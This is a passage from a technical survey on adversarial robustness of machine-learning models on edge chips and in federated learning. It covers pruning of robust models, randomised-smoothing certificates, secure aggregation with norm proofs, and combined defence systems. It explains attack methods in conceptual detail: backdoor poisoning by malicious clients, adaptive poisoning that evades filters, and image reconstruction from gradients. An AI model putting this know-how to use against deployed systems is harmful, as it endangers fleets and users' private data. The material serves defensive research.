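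Islam and colleagues assume a black-box attacker and a small network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, so their study provides little evidence about white-box attacks on image models. The errors depend on temperature and vary between chips. A manufacturer would need to find a voltage for each device that confuses attackers without making the detector unreliable, and a voltage that works for a camera in a cold garage might not work in a hot car.

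## Compressed robust models and certified predictions on edge chips

A fast chip can support robustness by running an adversarially trained model that would otherwise be too slow or too large for the device. It can also classify thousands of noisy copies of one image, enough to prove that no small change to the image would alter the answer. Neither method relies on detecting attacks or computing unpredictably. Sen and Dasgupta warn that robust training and certification often increase model size, training effort or delay, so the value of these methods at the edge depends on how far engineers can limit those increases.

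### How compression can weaken a robust model

Engineers usually shrink a network by quantising it and by pruning it, which means removing weights or whole channels (the feature maps that a layer computes). Both methods can lower robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged.

Suppose a model gives a stop sign a score of 2.0 for "stop" and 1.0 for "80 km/h", and an attacker can narrow this gap by at most 0.8, so the attack fails. If pruning removes a channel that contributed 0.3 to "stop", the gap shrinks to 0.7. The model still classifies the unaltered sign correctly, but the attack now succeeds. However, removing the channel may also weaken the attack. If the channel accounted for 0.4 of the attacker's 0.8, the attack still fails. Clean accuracy is the same in both cases, so engineers have to attack the pruned model to learn whether it is still robust.

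Quantisation can erase or enlarge a perturbation. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to multiples of 0.25 and an attack raises one of them by 0.03. If the activation rises from 0.30 to 0.33, both values round to 0.25 and the attack has no effect. If it rises from 0.36 to 0.39, it crosses the midpoint at 0.375, and the rounded value jumps from 0.25 to 0.50. For a random starting value, the chance of a jump is 12%, so the average shift stays at 0.03. But an attacker can search for changes that push many activations across a midpoint at once.

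Layers can amplify a shift. If each layer multiplies it by 1.3, a shift of 0.03 grows to 0.41 after ten layers, which is more than a full rounding step, so rounding can no longer erase it. With a factor of 0.9, the shift shrinks to about 0.01 and rounding usually removes it. Training that limits how much each layer can magnify a change therefore makes low precision safer. Over the same range of values, 8-bit steps are 17 times finer than 4-bit steps, so 8-bit rounding can add very little to a shift.

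An attacker can copy the behaviour of a chip with fixed precision because it rounds the same way every time, unlike a chip that switches precision at random.

### ARMOR: pruning guided by robustness and hardware cost

Synthetic aperture radar produces images of vehicles and ships through cloud and at night. Satellites that analyse these images on board have little power and memory. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, compress adversarially trained recognition networks and build an FPGA circuit to match:

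1. Train the network on PGD-10 examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
2. For every channel, estimate its saliency, which is how much the model relies on it, and its hardware gain, which is the time or circuitry that removing it would save.
3. Remove the channel with the highest ratio of gain to saliency.
4. Attack the smaller network with PGD-20. Return to step 2 unless robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value.
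5. Choose one of the versions saved along the way, retrain it adversarially for ten epochs and convert its main layers to 8 bits.
6. Generate a circuit that fits the remaining channels.

For example, removing channel A might save 0.04 milliseconds, and removing channel B only 0.01. If their saliencies are 0.20 and 0.02, their ratios of time saved to saliency are 0.2 and 0.5, so B is removed first.

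The best saliency measure tested multiplies a channel's output by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss would change without that channel. The measure is calculated on unaltered images, so it reflects robustness only indirectly. The attack in step 4 tests robustness directly.

The hardware estimate accounts for effects that a count of weights would miss. If a chip computes 32 channels at a time, a layer with 64 channels needs two passes, and so does a layer with 33. Going from 33 channels to 32 halves the number of passes. In tests without retraining, pruning with the hardware estimate nearly always preserved higher robust accuracy at a given speed than pruning by saliency alone.

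The table compares the original networks with the pruned 8-bit versions. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255.

| Network and images | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, vehicles | 97.57% | 97.48% | 75.71% | 73.77% | 3.6× |
| AlexNet, vehicles | 92.29% | 92.41% | 75.42% | 73.11% | 18.3× |
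| Two-Stream, vehicles | 94.76% | 94.06% | 83.79% | 82.47% | 5.6× |
| Attn-CNN, ships | 54.52% | 52.75% | 42.36% | 40.74% | 3.0× |
| AlexNet, ships | 44.96% | 44.56% | 39.04% | 38.99% | 12.8× |
| Two-Stream, ships | 52.05% | 51.40% | 41.81% | 41.29% | 4.2× |

Compression lowers the networks' robust accuracy by at most 2.3 points. AlexNet shrinks by a factor of 18.3 because it starts out oversized, at 228 MB. Quantisation reduces its size by a factor of 4 and pruning by a further 4.6. Two-Stream starts at only 1 MB, and pruning shrinks it by a factor of 1.4 at most. Converting the unpruned networks to 8 bits changed their robust accuracy by no more than 0.7 points, as expected given the small rounding steps.

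Heavier pruning reduces robust accuracy more. On the ZCU104, a smaller FPGA board comparable to those used in space, the fastest version of Attn-CNN cut the time per image from 17.38 to 3.33 milliseconds, but robust accuracy fell from 75.71% to 70.76%. This relative loss of 6.5% exceeds the 5% tolerance. The tolerance applies only during pruning, on a small set of images, so the finished model can lose more.

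PGD-20 is also the only attack in these comparisons, and it closely resembles the attack used in training. AutoAttack would be a better test of whether compression introduces weaknesses that PGD misses.

### What ARMOR's speed-ups compare

ARMOR's main results show latency up to 68.1 times lower than on a CPU and 6.4 times lower than on a GPU. Both figures compare a compressed network on the FPGA with an uncompressed one on the other processor. The next table adds the same comparisons when both networks are compressed.

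| Network and images | Other processor | Time there | Time on FPGA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ships | CPU, uncompressed | 13.339 ms | 0.196 ms | 68.1 |
| AlexNet, ships | CPU, compressed | 1.658 ms | 0.196 ms | 8.5 |
| Attn-CNN, vehicles | GPU, uncompressed | 2.822 ms | 0.438 ms | 6.4 |
| Attn-CNN, vehicles | GPU, compressed | 0.492 ms | 0.438 ms | 1.1 |

Across all six combinations of network and dataset, the compressed networks took between 0.97 and 2.4 times as long on the GPU as on the FPGA. The FPGA's energy advantage was more consistent, with the GPU using 2.1 to 5.3 times as much per image. The FPGA was an Alveo U280, a data-centre card rather than a typical edge chip.

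The matching circuit makes pruning more useful. Pruning the 8-bit AlexNet for vehicle images reduced its running time on the GPU only from 0.405 to 0.395 milliseconds, because GPU software handles irregular channel counts poorly. On the FPGA, the running time fell from 0.984 to 0.219 milliseconds.

### Randomised smoothing: a vote with a guarantee

A high score against PGD does not rule out a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every attack within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that an ordinary classifier f is most likely to choose when the image x has random noise added:

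g(x) = the class c with the highest P[ f(x + noise) = c ]

The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the device estimates them by voting:

1. It classifies a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
2. It classifies n fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and counts the votes for the candidate.
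3. From this count it computes p, a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true probability. The chance that the bound is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, it returns the candidate and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Except with probability α, g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x.

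To see where the formula comes from, suppose p = 0.90. The worst-case classifier with this probability has a straight decision boundary 1.28σ from the image, because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. An attacker must move the image 1.28σ to put half the noisy copies on the wrong side, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64.

The bound p allows for chance variation in the vote. If 950 of 1,000 copies vote for "stop", p is about 0.92 and the radius is about 1.4σ, whereas using the observed share of 0.95 directly would give 1.64σ.

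The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier f, so the certificate can apply directly to a pruned, 8-bit model on a chip. The classifier may even be random, so a noisy analogue chip could also compute the votes, provided its errors were independent from one run to the next. The weights and gradients don't need to be secret, so the guarantee holds even against a federated learning participant with a full copy of the model, as long as that participant can't predict the noise.

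However, the vote gives small radii or none unless f can recognise noisy images. Engineers therefore train f on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the best models of Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with 44% accuracy on clean images.

### The cost of a certificate

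Even if all n copies vote for the same class, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), which limits the radius however good the model is. The table uses α = 0.001 and assumes one millisecond per inference.

| Votes | Highest possible p | Highest possible radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.5σ | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ | 10 s |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ | 100 s |

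Using 100,000 votes instead of 100 takes a thousand times as long and raises the largest radius that can be certified by a factor of about 2.5. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 votes, but their formula gives about 218,000.

A chip processing video at 30 frames per second has about 33 milliseconds per frame. It would have to be 3,000 times faster than the one in this example to make 100,000 votes in that time. It would also have to generate about 300 million random numbers per certificate for images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. At ARMOR's best speed of about 0.2 milliseconds per vote, 100,000 votes would take 20 seconds, but 100 votes would take 20 milliseconds.

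A device that certifies every frame also needs a lower failure probability. With α = 0.001, up to 108 certificates per hour of video could be false. Reducing α to one in a million lowers this to about one every nine hours, but also reduces the largest radius that 100 votes can certify from 1.5σ to 1.1σ.

A device can use smoothing without certifying every answer. Engineers certify a sample of test images in advance, and the device then takes a short vote on each new image and returns the winner without a radius. On a graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image with 100 votes, compared with 110 seconds to certify one. With 100 votes, the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker could raise this rate by altering images so that two classes receive almost equal votes.

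### Faster certification on edge boards

Some methods reduce the number of votes and keep the guarantee. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the number of votes separately for each image and report a speed-up of more than three times for a loss of 0.05 in certified radius. Another approach uses confidence bounds that stay valid however often the device checks them, so the device can stop voting as soon as the result is clear enough. In a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), this approach reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on a data-centre GPU, with almost the same certified accuracy. The input-specific method took 6.6 seconds, a smaller speed-up than its designers reported.

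Other methods predict the result of the vote instead of holding it. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to make this prediction and reports certification nearly 600 times faster. But the second network can be wrong about a new image, and Lin and colleagues note that the method lacks formal guarantees.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), runs the network on the image only once. It treats the network as roughly linear around that image, calculates how the noise would spread the class scores, and draws 100,000 samples from an approximation of the resulting class probabilities. Each sample is a short list of numbers (ten for CIFAR-10), so drawing it takes far less time than classifying a noisy image.

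Both methods were measured on two small boards, using CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the time for ordinary smoothing divided by 1,000, which estimates the time for 100 votes.

| Board and network | 100,000 votes | LBS | 100 votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 0.09 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 0.03 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 0.69 s |
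| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 0.24 s |

Lin and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that LBS preserves formal guarantees without training on noisy images. With σ = 0.5, a certified radius of 1.0 requires the right class to win at least 97.7% of noisy votes. LBS assigns such a radius to 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained without noise. When they counted real votes from a network trained the same way, they could confirm a majority for the right class on only 8.4% of images. Most of the LBS certificates in this test therefore cannot be valid for the smoothed classifier.

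The likely cause is the linear approximation, which holds only for small changes to the input. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, far larger than any of the certified radii. The confidence bound accounts for random variation in the 100,000 samples, but not for the error from treating the network as linear.

In all four cases, 100 real votes would take less time than LBS. Those 100 votes would also give a genuine certificate, with a radius of at most 1.5σ, if the network were trained on noisy images and a few extra votes were used to choose the candidate.

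### What a certified radius covers

The device certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the attacker has moved the image by 0.5 and the device certifies a radius of 0.75 around the altered version. The original lies within that radius, so the attack has not changed the label g gives. That label may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that g gives the same label to every image within the radius.

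Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by all 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Tests of adversarial training commonly use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a change within that budget can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, ordinary smoothing with a noise-trained network certified only 21.8% of images at the smaller radius of 1.0. Adversarially trained models often score higher at 8/255, but without a guarantee.

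A sticker moves the image much further from the original. If it covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by half the range, the change has a length of about 17. Even with σ = 1.0, 100,000 unanimous votes certify the label only against changes up to a length of 3.8, so the certificate cannot show whether the sticker will fool the model. If the sticker does fool it, the camera may even certify the wrong label, because slightly different pictures of the same stickered sign would fool the model too.

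Smoothing can certify predictions against some physical changes if the noise has the same form as the change. For rotation, the device classifies copies of the image turned by random angles. If the angles are drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, the label is stable for rotations up to σ · (p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes. With σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 8 degrees. The certificate covers a tilted sign, but not one that has also been altered with stickers.

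### Federated training for certified models

Federated training can produce the base classifier f, because the certificate depends only on the finished model's predictions on noisy inputs. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) combines smoothing with adversarial training on each client. In its method, Fed-SmoothAdv, a client looks for a change to an image that makes the average prediction over several noisy copies wrong, then trains on noisy versions of the altered image. The server then averages the models as in FedAvg.

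The simulation used 1,000 devices with 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and 100 devices took part in each round. Certified accuracy was slightly below that of central training and hardly changed when half of each device's images came from a single class. This is surprising because non-IID data greatly reduced robust accuracy in other studies. However, the devices held 500,000 images in total, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so many images must have been on more than one device. This overlap makes the test easier than training across a fleet where every vehicle has its own images.

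One version of Fed-SmoothAdv may suit edge accelerators. It estimates the attack direction from the model's outputs on noisy copies, so that step needs only forward passes, which an inference chip can run. Updating the weights still requires a backward pass. This version trained two to three times faster with almost the same certified accuracy. But it used only two noisy copies per estimate, and for an image with 3,072 values, that makes the estimated direction close to random. Training on noise may therefore account for most of the benefit. The published comparison does not include training on noise without an attack, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

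In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used the simpler method of training on randomly altered images, without adversarial training. They certified models against pixel changes, rotation and translation. When the data was divided among four clients, each could train a good rotation-resistant model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, each had less data, and federated training improved certified robustness by more than 20%. The data was divided randomly, so these results do not show how well the method works on non-IID data.

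They also tried a less demanding arrangement, in which ten clients first trained an ordinary shared model and then each adapted its own copy with noisy, rotated or shifted images. This greatly improved certified robustness and, when the alterations were small, beat robust training on local data alone. A camera fleet could therefore leave robust training until the end and adapt each model to local conditions. Each vehicle would then have a different model, so a certificate for one would not apply to the others.

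## Systems that combine the defences and conflicts between them

A company that wants to keep images private, protect training from malicious clients and produce a robust model has to run several defences at once, and some of them interfere with each other. Secure aggregation hides the individual client updates that the median and Krum have to compare, and adversarial training can make a client's update reveal more about its images.

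### Proving that a hidden update is small

Norm bounding is the easiest robust rule to combine with secure aggregation because it looks at one update at a time. The server can't measure the length of a masked update, however, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that it can't trust malicious clients to limit themselves. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

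1. The client rounds the change in each weight to a small whole number w. It sends a commitment gʷhʳ, where g and h are public and r is the mask. The commitment hides w, but the client can't later claim a different value.
2. The client attaches a proof that every w lies in the allowed range.
3. The server multiplies the clients' commitments. Since g⁴ · g⁷ · g⁻² = g⁹, the product contains the sum of the updates.
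4. The server removes the combined mask, as in ordinary secure aggregation, and reads the sum.

A bound on the ℓ2 length needs an extra proof because the numbers wrap around at a large limit. If they wrapped at 101, an update with the values 10 and 1 would have a sum of squares of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps to 0. The client therefore has to prove that both the individual numbers and the sum of their squares are small.

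On a cloud server, proving that 8,192 weights lie within a range took 5.50 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.57 seconds. The commitments and proof came to about 1.57 MB, nearly 50 times the size of the same weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a client would need about two hours per round for the 11 million weights of ResNet-18. A camera's processor would be slower than the cloud server.

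RoFL can save time by checking only some weights, which the server chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. If 1% of an update's weights break the limit, a check of 500 random weights misses all of them only 0.7% of the time. This shortcut doesn't work for the ℓ2 bound, because a single oversized number can make the sum wrap around.

Lycklama and colleagues also found that a single malicious client among the 30 or 40 selected could plant a backdoor in one round if there was no norm bound. A bound prevented this, even against three attack methods designed to work within it. It also stopped an attacker who took part in every round from making the model classify green cars as birds, and did so with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

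Bounds were much less effective for rare inputs, such as a 7 written with a crossbar, which few honest clients have in their data. The yellow-square backdoor probably uses a rare input too, since honest vehicles would almost never see such a sign and so would not train the model to read it correctly. A bound also applies to each client separately, so an attacker with 20 fake clients can send 20 updates of the maximum length. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* focuses on backdoor attacks that use fake clients against protocols of this type.

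### Clients that check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses secret sharing to let the other clients check each hidden update. For example, to hide the number 7, client A picks a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives four other clients its values at x = 1 to 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. One value alone reveals nothing, but any two determine the line and so the 7. If one client falsely reports 20 instead of 13, the other three values still lie on a line, which exposes the error.

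The clients can also add numbers without seeing them. If client B hides a 4 with the line 4 + 5x, its values are 9, 14, 19 and 24. Adding these to the values that hide the 7 gives 19, 27, 35 and 43, which lie on the line 11 + 8x, and the server learns only the sum, 11. In EIFFeL, each client shares its whole update this way, together with a proof that the update passes the server's test. The other clients check the proof and add up only the updates that pass, so one bad update can't force the server to abandon the round.

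With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. The amount of communication is a concern for larger models, because each client sends a full-length share to each of the 99 others. Before any compression, that is 99 times as many numbers as in an ordinary update. By the formula in the paper, the error correction can handle at most 32 malicious clients out of 100, and fewer if some clients drop out.

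EIFFeL accepts any test that uses only one update and public information. Such a test could check the update's length, or compare its direction with that of an update computed from public data. EIFFeL can't use the median or Krum as tests because they compare private updates with each other.

An enclave on the server can run any rule, including these two, and release only the result. The main drawbacks are the memory it needs and the need to trust the hardware. A hundred updates, each with a million 32-bit weights, take up 400 MB, and Krum has to compare 4,950 pairs of them. Sen and Dasgupta note that many microcontrollers lack full enclave support, but this matters less when the enclave is on the server, since the clients only have to encrypt their updates and check the server's attestation.

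### Adversarial training can make updates more revealing

Earlier studies had found that adversarial training makes membership inference easier. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022) showed that adversarial training can also help a server reconstruct images from large batches, which normally resist gradient matching.

The attack first recovers each image's features r, the inputs to the network's last layer. For one image, the gradient for the weights of the correct class is −(1 − p) · r, where p is the probability the model gives that class. For any other class, the gradient is that class's probability times r. The server receives the average of these gradients over the batch.

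In this example with invented probabilities, a batch contains a stop sign with features r₁ and an "80 km/h" sign with features r₂. Late in ordinary training, the model might give "stop" a probability of 0.98 for the first image and 0.01 for the second. The gradient for "stop" is then proportional to −0.02 r₁ + 0.01 r₂, so a third of the mixture comes from the wrong image. In adversarial training, the attack might lower the first probability to 0.30 and raise the second to 0.05. The gradient is then proportional to −0.70 r₁ + 0.05 r₂, and only 7% of the mixture comes from the wrong image.

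In the second step, the server searches for an image that produces the recovered features. This search also works better on adversarially trained models; on ordinary models, it produced meaningless patterns.

The experiments used ImageNet photographs in batches of 256. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the attack recovered the features of about 3,500 of 5,000 images almost perfectly, compared with fewer than 1,000 for an ordinary ResNet-18. Models with stronger adversarial training leaked more. Many of the reconstructed images clearly showed the object, sometimes with details such as the branches behind a bird.

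The test conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang, Chen and Li used pre-trained models instead of running a federation, assumed one local training step, and kept the best result from five batches for each image. They also assumed that no two images in a batch shared a label. That is plausible with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a batch of 256 road signs would contain many repeated labels, so the attack would recover a blend of features. Few later tests seem to relax these conditions, so the risk for a real fleet is uncertain.

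Secure aggregation should make this attack much harder, as it does with gradient matching, but it also makes updates harder to inspect. Another option is to keep the last layer on the client, as Lorica does, because the attack's first step needs that layer's gradients. However, this gives every client a different model.

### Clipping, noise and the robust boundary

Differential privacy limits the length of updates and adds noise, and both could hurt a robust model more than an ordinary one. In the example of the two signs, adversarial training raised the factor on r₁ from 0.02 to 0.70. If updates stay this large, engineers have to choose between a higher clipping limit, which requires proportionally more noise, and a low one, which removes most of each update.

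A robust model also has less room for error. In the earlier example of a sign classifier with a single threshold, any threshold between 0.30 and 0.70 classified unaltered signs correctly, but only those between 0.45 and 0.55 withstood the attack. If training aims for 0.50 and privacy noise shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold stays in the wider range 95% of the time but in the narrower one only 38% of the time.

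Generating adversarial examples doesn't by itself weaken the privacy guarantee for individual images. Each example depends on one image and the shared model, so clipping its gradient still limits that image's influence. With batch normalisation, clipping that gradient is not enough, because each image also affects the gradients of the others in its batch. Methods that depend on batch normalisation layers, such as SAFE and FedRBN, would need changes before engineers could apply record-level protection.

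Clipping also helps, because it is the same operation as norm bounding, which limits poisoning. Only experiments can show how much robust accuracy a real model loses to differential privacy. The experiments on the three combined systems described below don't measure this loss, because none of them tests adversarial inputs on a model trained with privacy noise.

### One shared model on different chips

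Federated averaging gives every vehicle the same weights, but older and newer vehicles may run them on different chips, and the robust accuracy that the company measures at full precision may not hold on every chip. Converting ARMOR's unpruned networks to 8 bits hardly changed their robust accuracy, but the analogue crossbars that Tao and colleagues simulated considerably lowered the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. The company would therefore have to test the model against attacks on each type of chip before releasing it.

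Detectors built into the chip are also hard to combine with federated learning, because engineers calibrate them with training images, which stay on the vehicles. Ptolemy, for example, needs to know which neurons each class normally uses. Each vehicle could record these neurons in bitmasks, and the server could combine the masks by bitwise OR. But a malicious vehicle could then send a mask of all ones. Every neuron would count as normal for that class, and a stop sign altered with stickers would get a perfect score. The server could instead keep only neurons that several vehicles report, but this might cause false alarms on unusual signs. The server would also have to repeat the calibration for every new version of the model.

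### Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, combine device attestation, robust aggregation and adversarial training to detect intrusions in industrial networks. "Zero trust" means that the system checks every device again in every round:

1. Each device trains on its own data, with 30% of it turned into adversarial examples by FGSM or PGD.
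2. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, signs a fingerprint of the device's software. A nearby server, called a fog node, checks the signature.
3. The fog node uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's answers. It scores each update by how closely its feature importances match a reference.
4. The fog node removes updates that score more than two standard deviations below the mean and gives the rest more weight if they have high scores, accurate predictions and more data. A cloud server then averages the results from all fog nodes.

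The tests used three network traffic datasets and 100 devices with non-IID data. The next table shows what each part of the system contributed on one of the datasets, Edge-IIoTset. In the poisoning test, 30% of devices trained on false labels. The adversarial test used FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Configuration | Clean | Poisoned training | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 94.2% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
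| With attestation only | 94.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| With SHAP aggregation only | 97.1% | 91.4% | 72.8% |
| With adversarial training only | 96.8% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| All three | 97.8% | 93.2% | 89.3% |

Robust aggregation helped mainly against poisoning, and adversarial training mainly against adversarial inputs. As expected, attestation made almost no difference to either, because it doesn't check a device's training data. It should be more useful against clients that an attacker simulates on a laptop, since they have no genuine TPM.

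Under PGD-20, the complete system reached 84.7%, compared with 63.9% for FedAvg. FedAvg's score is surprisingly high, given that PGD reduced ordinary image models to about 0%. The task may be easier or the attack weaker. FGSM and PGD also change the 40 features that the model receives, which are computed from the traffic, and an attacker may not be able to produce real traffic with those changes.

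The filter, as described, can't explain the poisoning results. Malicious devices had an average score of 0.42 and honest ones 0.89. If 30% of devices are malicious, the overall mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is at least 0.22. The cut-off, two standard deviations below the mean, is then at most 0.32, so a typical malicious device passes. In general, such a cut-off can't remove a group with identical low scores if it makes up 20% or more of the devices. The paper's proof uses the standard deviation of the honest devices alone, which isn't available to a real server. The lower weights for low-scoring and inaccurate updates may account for part of the protection.

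Singh and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the filter and keeps feature importances stable while poisoning the model. This attacker reduced accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for an attacker without that constraint. They present the smaller loss as evidence that the filter limits attackers, but it is still well above the 4.6 points lost in the ordinary poisoning test. Slow poisoning over 50 rounds also evaded the filter and reduced accuracy by 7.3%. When 40% of devices colluded, accuracy fell to 78.4%. None of the adaptive tests involved adversarial inputs.

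Honest devices can also be quarantined. When each device had data from only one class, the filter wrongly removed 8.2% of honest updates. Each removal halves the device's trust score, which can't exceed 1.0, and devices below 0.6 go into quarantine, so one false alarm is always enough to quarantine an honest device. If false alarms were independent, 57% of honest devices would be quarantined at least once within ten rounds.

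The system doesn't resolve the conflict between inspection and privacy. Encryption protects the updates only on their way to the fog nodes, which read each one individually, so anyone who controls a fog node could attempt gradient inversion.

### What ran on real hardware

Singh and colleagues list a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, as their edge device, but they report no separate running time, memory use or energy use for it. A complete round took 28.2 seconds, 97% longer than a FedAvg round. Adversarial training added 6.9 seconds, SHAP 3.1 and attestation 0.4. They concede that this may be too much for battery-powered sensors, and report that attacking only selected samples cuts the overhead to 43% but lowers robustness by 2.1%. They give conflicting figures for larger systems, with less than 30 seconds per round for 10,000 devices but 127 seconds for 1,000.

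The researchers used a software emulator instead of a real TPM chip. Checking a device took 4.2 milliseconds, and they expect a real chip to add 5 to 15 milliseconds. Tests on an emulator can show that the protocol works, but not that the signing key would be safe from an intruder with physical access. The researchers based their claimed false acceptance rate, below one in ten million, on the strength of the signature scheme, not on attacks on a device.

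### Two other combined systems

Philip-Kpae, Imoize and colleagues, in *A Lightweight Edge AI Framework for Secure and Scalable IoT Systems* (2026), combine federated learning with compression, noise added for privacy, encrypted aggregation and outlier detection. They simulated three devices with synthetic sensor readings and one malicious device, and calculated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by an assumed energy per operation.

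The framework has the first conflict but does not address it. Its algorithm encrypts each update and then measures the update's distance from the median, but the paper does not explain how the server can measure encrypted updates. The algorithm also lists the averaging step before the detection step. The malicious device scored above 80 against a threshold of 4.42, but the researchers set that threshold at twice the mean score of the devices they knew to be honest. They also count a 46.7% reduction in noise variance as an improvement, although less noise normally means weaker privacy.

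*Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (Alqattan, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Newcastle University, studies hierarchical federated learning, in which regional servers average their clients' models before a central server combines the results. The simulations had 100 clients and used FedAvg at every level. Alqattan reports that the hierarchy recovers well from untargeted poisoning but remains vulnerable to backdoors, especially when malicious clients are within reach of two regional servers.

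The extra levels can also hide an attacker. If four honest clients send +1 and a malicious one sends −4, their regional average is 0, which does not stand out at the central server. Alqattan found that more levels and more varied data can make malicious activity harder to detect. Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning avoids this problem by filtering updates before the first average.

Alqattan also trained the models adversarially and tested them on six attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average error rate fell from 48.4% with ordinary two-level federated learning to 43.9% with three levels and 41.6% with four. But regional servers in the four-level system ran 120 rounds of averaging, compared with 20 in the two-level system, so the extra training may explain the gain. On MNIST, three levels did worse than two.

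Some of the error rates are implausibly low for a strong attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the four-level model misclassified only 0.9% of PGD images, whereas the centrally trained model of Zizzo and colleagues misclassified about 20%. The adversarial images may have been made for the undefended model rather than the one under test. One of the six attacks was an adversarial patch, which resembles a sticker more than it resembles small changes to every pixel. The patch still caused error rates of 35% to 44% in the federated CIFAR-10 models with adversarial training.

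| System | Training attackers | Adversarial inputs | Adaptive tests | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 10–30% of devices in the main tests, 40% in a collusion test | FGSM, PGD-7, PGD-20 | Poisoning only | Raspberry Pi 4 listed, no separate results; TPM emulated |
| Philip-Kpae and colleagues | One malicious device | None | None | Simulated |
| Alqattan | 1–10 clients or regional servers | Six attacks, including a patch | None reported for the defended models | Simulated network |

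### One attacker against the whole combination

None of these three systems includes a hardware defence that works during inference, such as random precision or an input detector. Each was also tested against poisoning and adversarial inputs in separate experiments. Fu and colleagues tested adversarial training and random precision together against an adaptive attack, but trained the model centrally. Queyrut and colleagues designed Pelta for federated learning, but tested it only in simulation.

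Results from testing each defence separately may not hold against an attacker who controls one vehicle in the fleet. That attacker can send poisoned updates, keep every version of the model and measure how the vehicle's chip behaves. For instance, the attacker could train the yellow-square backdoor at every precision from 4 to 16 bits, and random precision would then probably give no protection against it.
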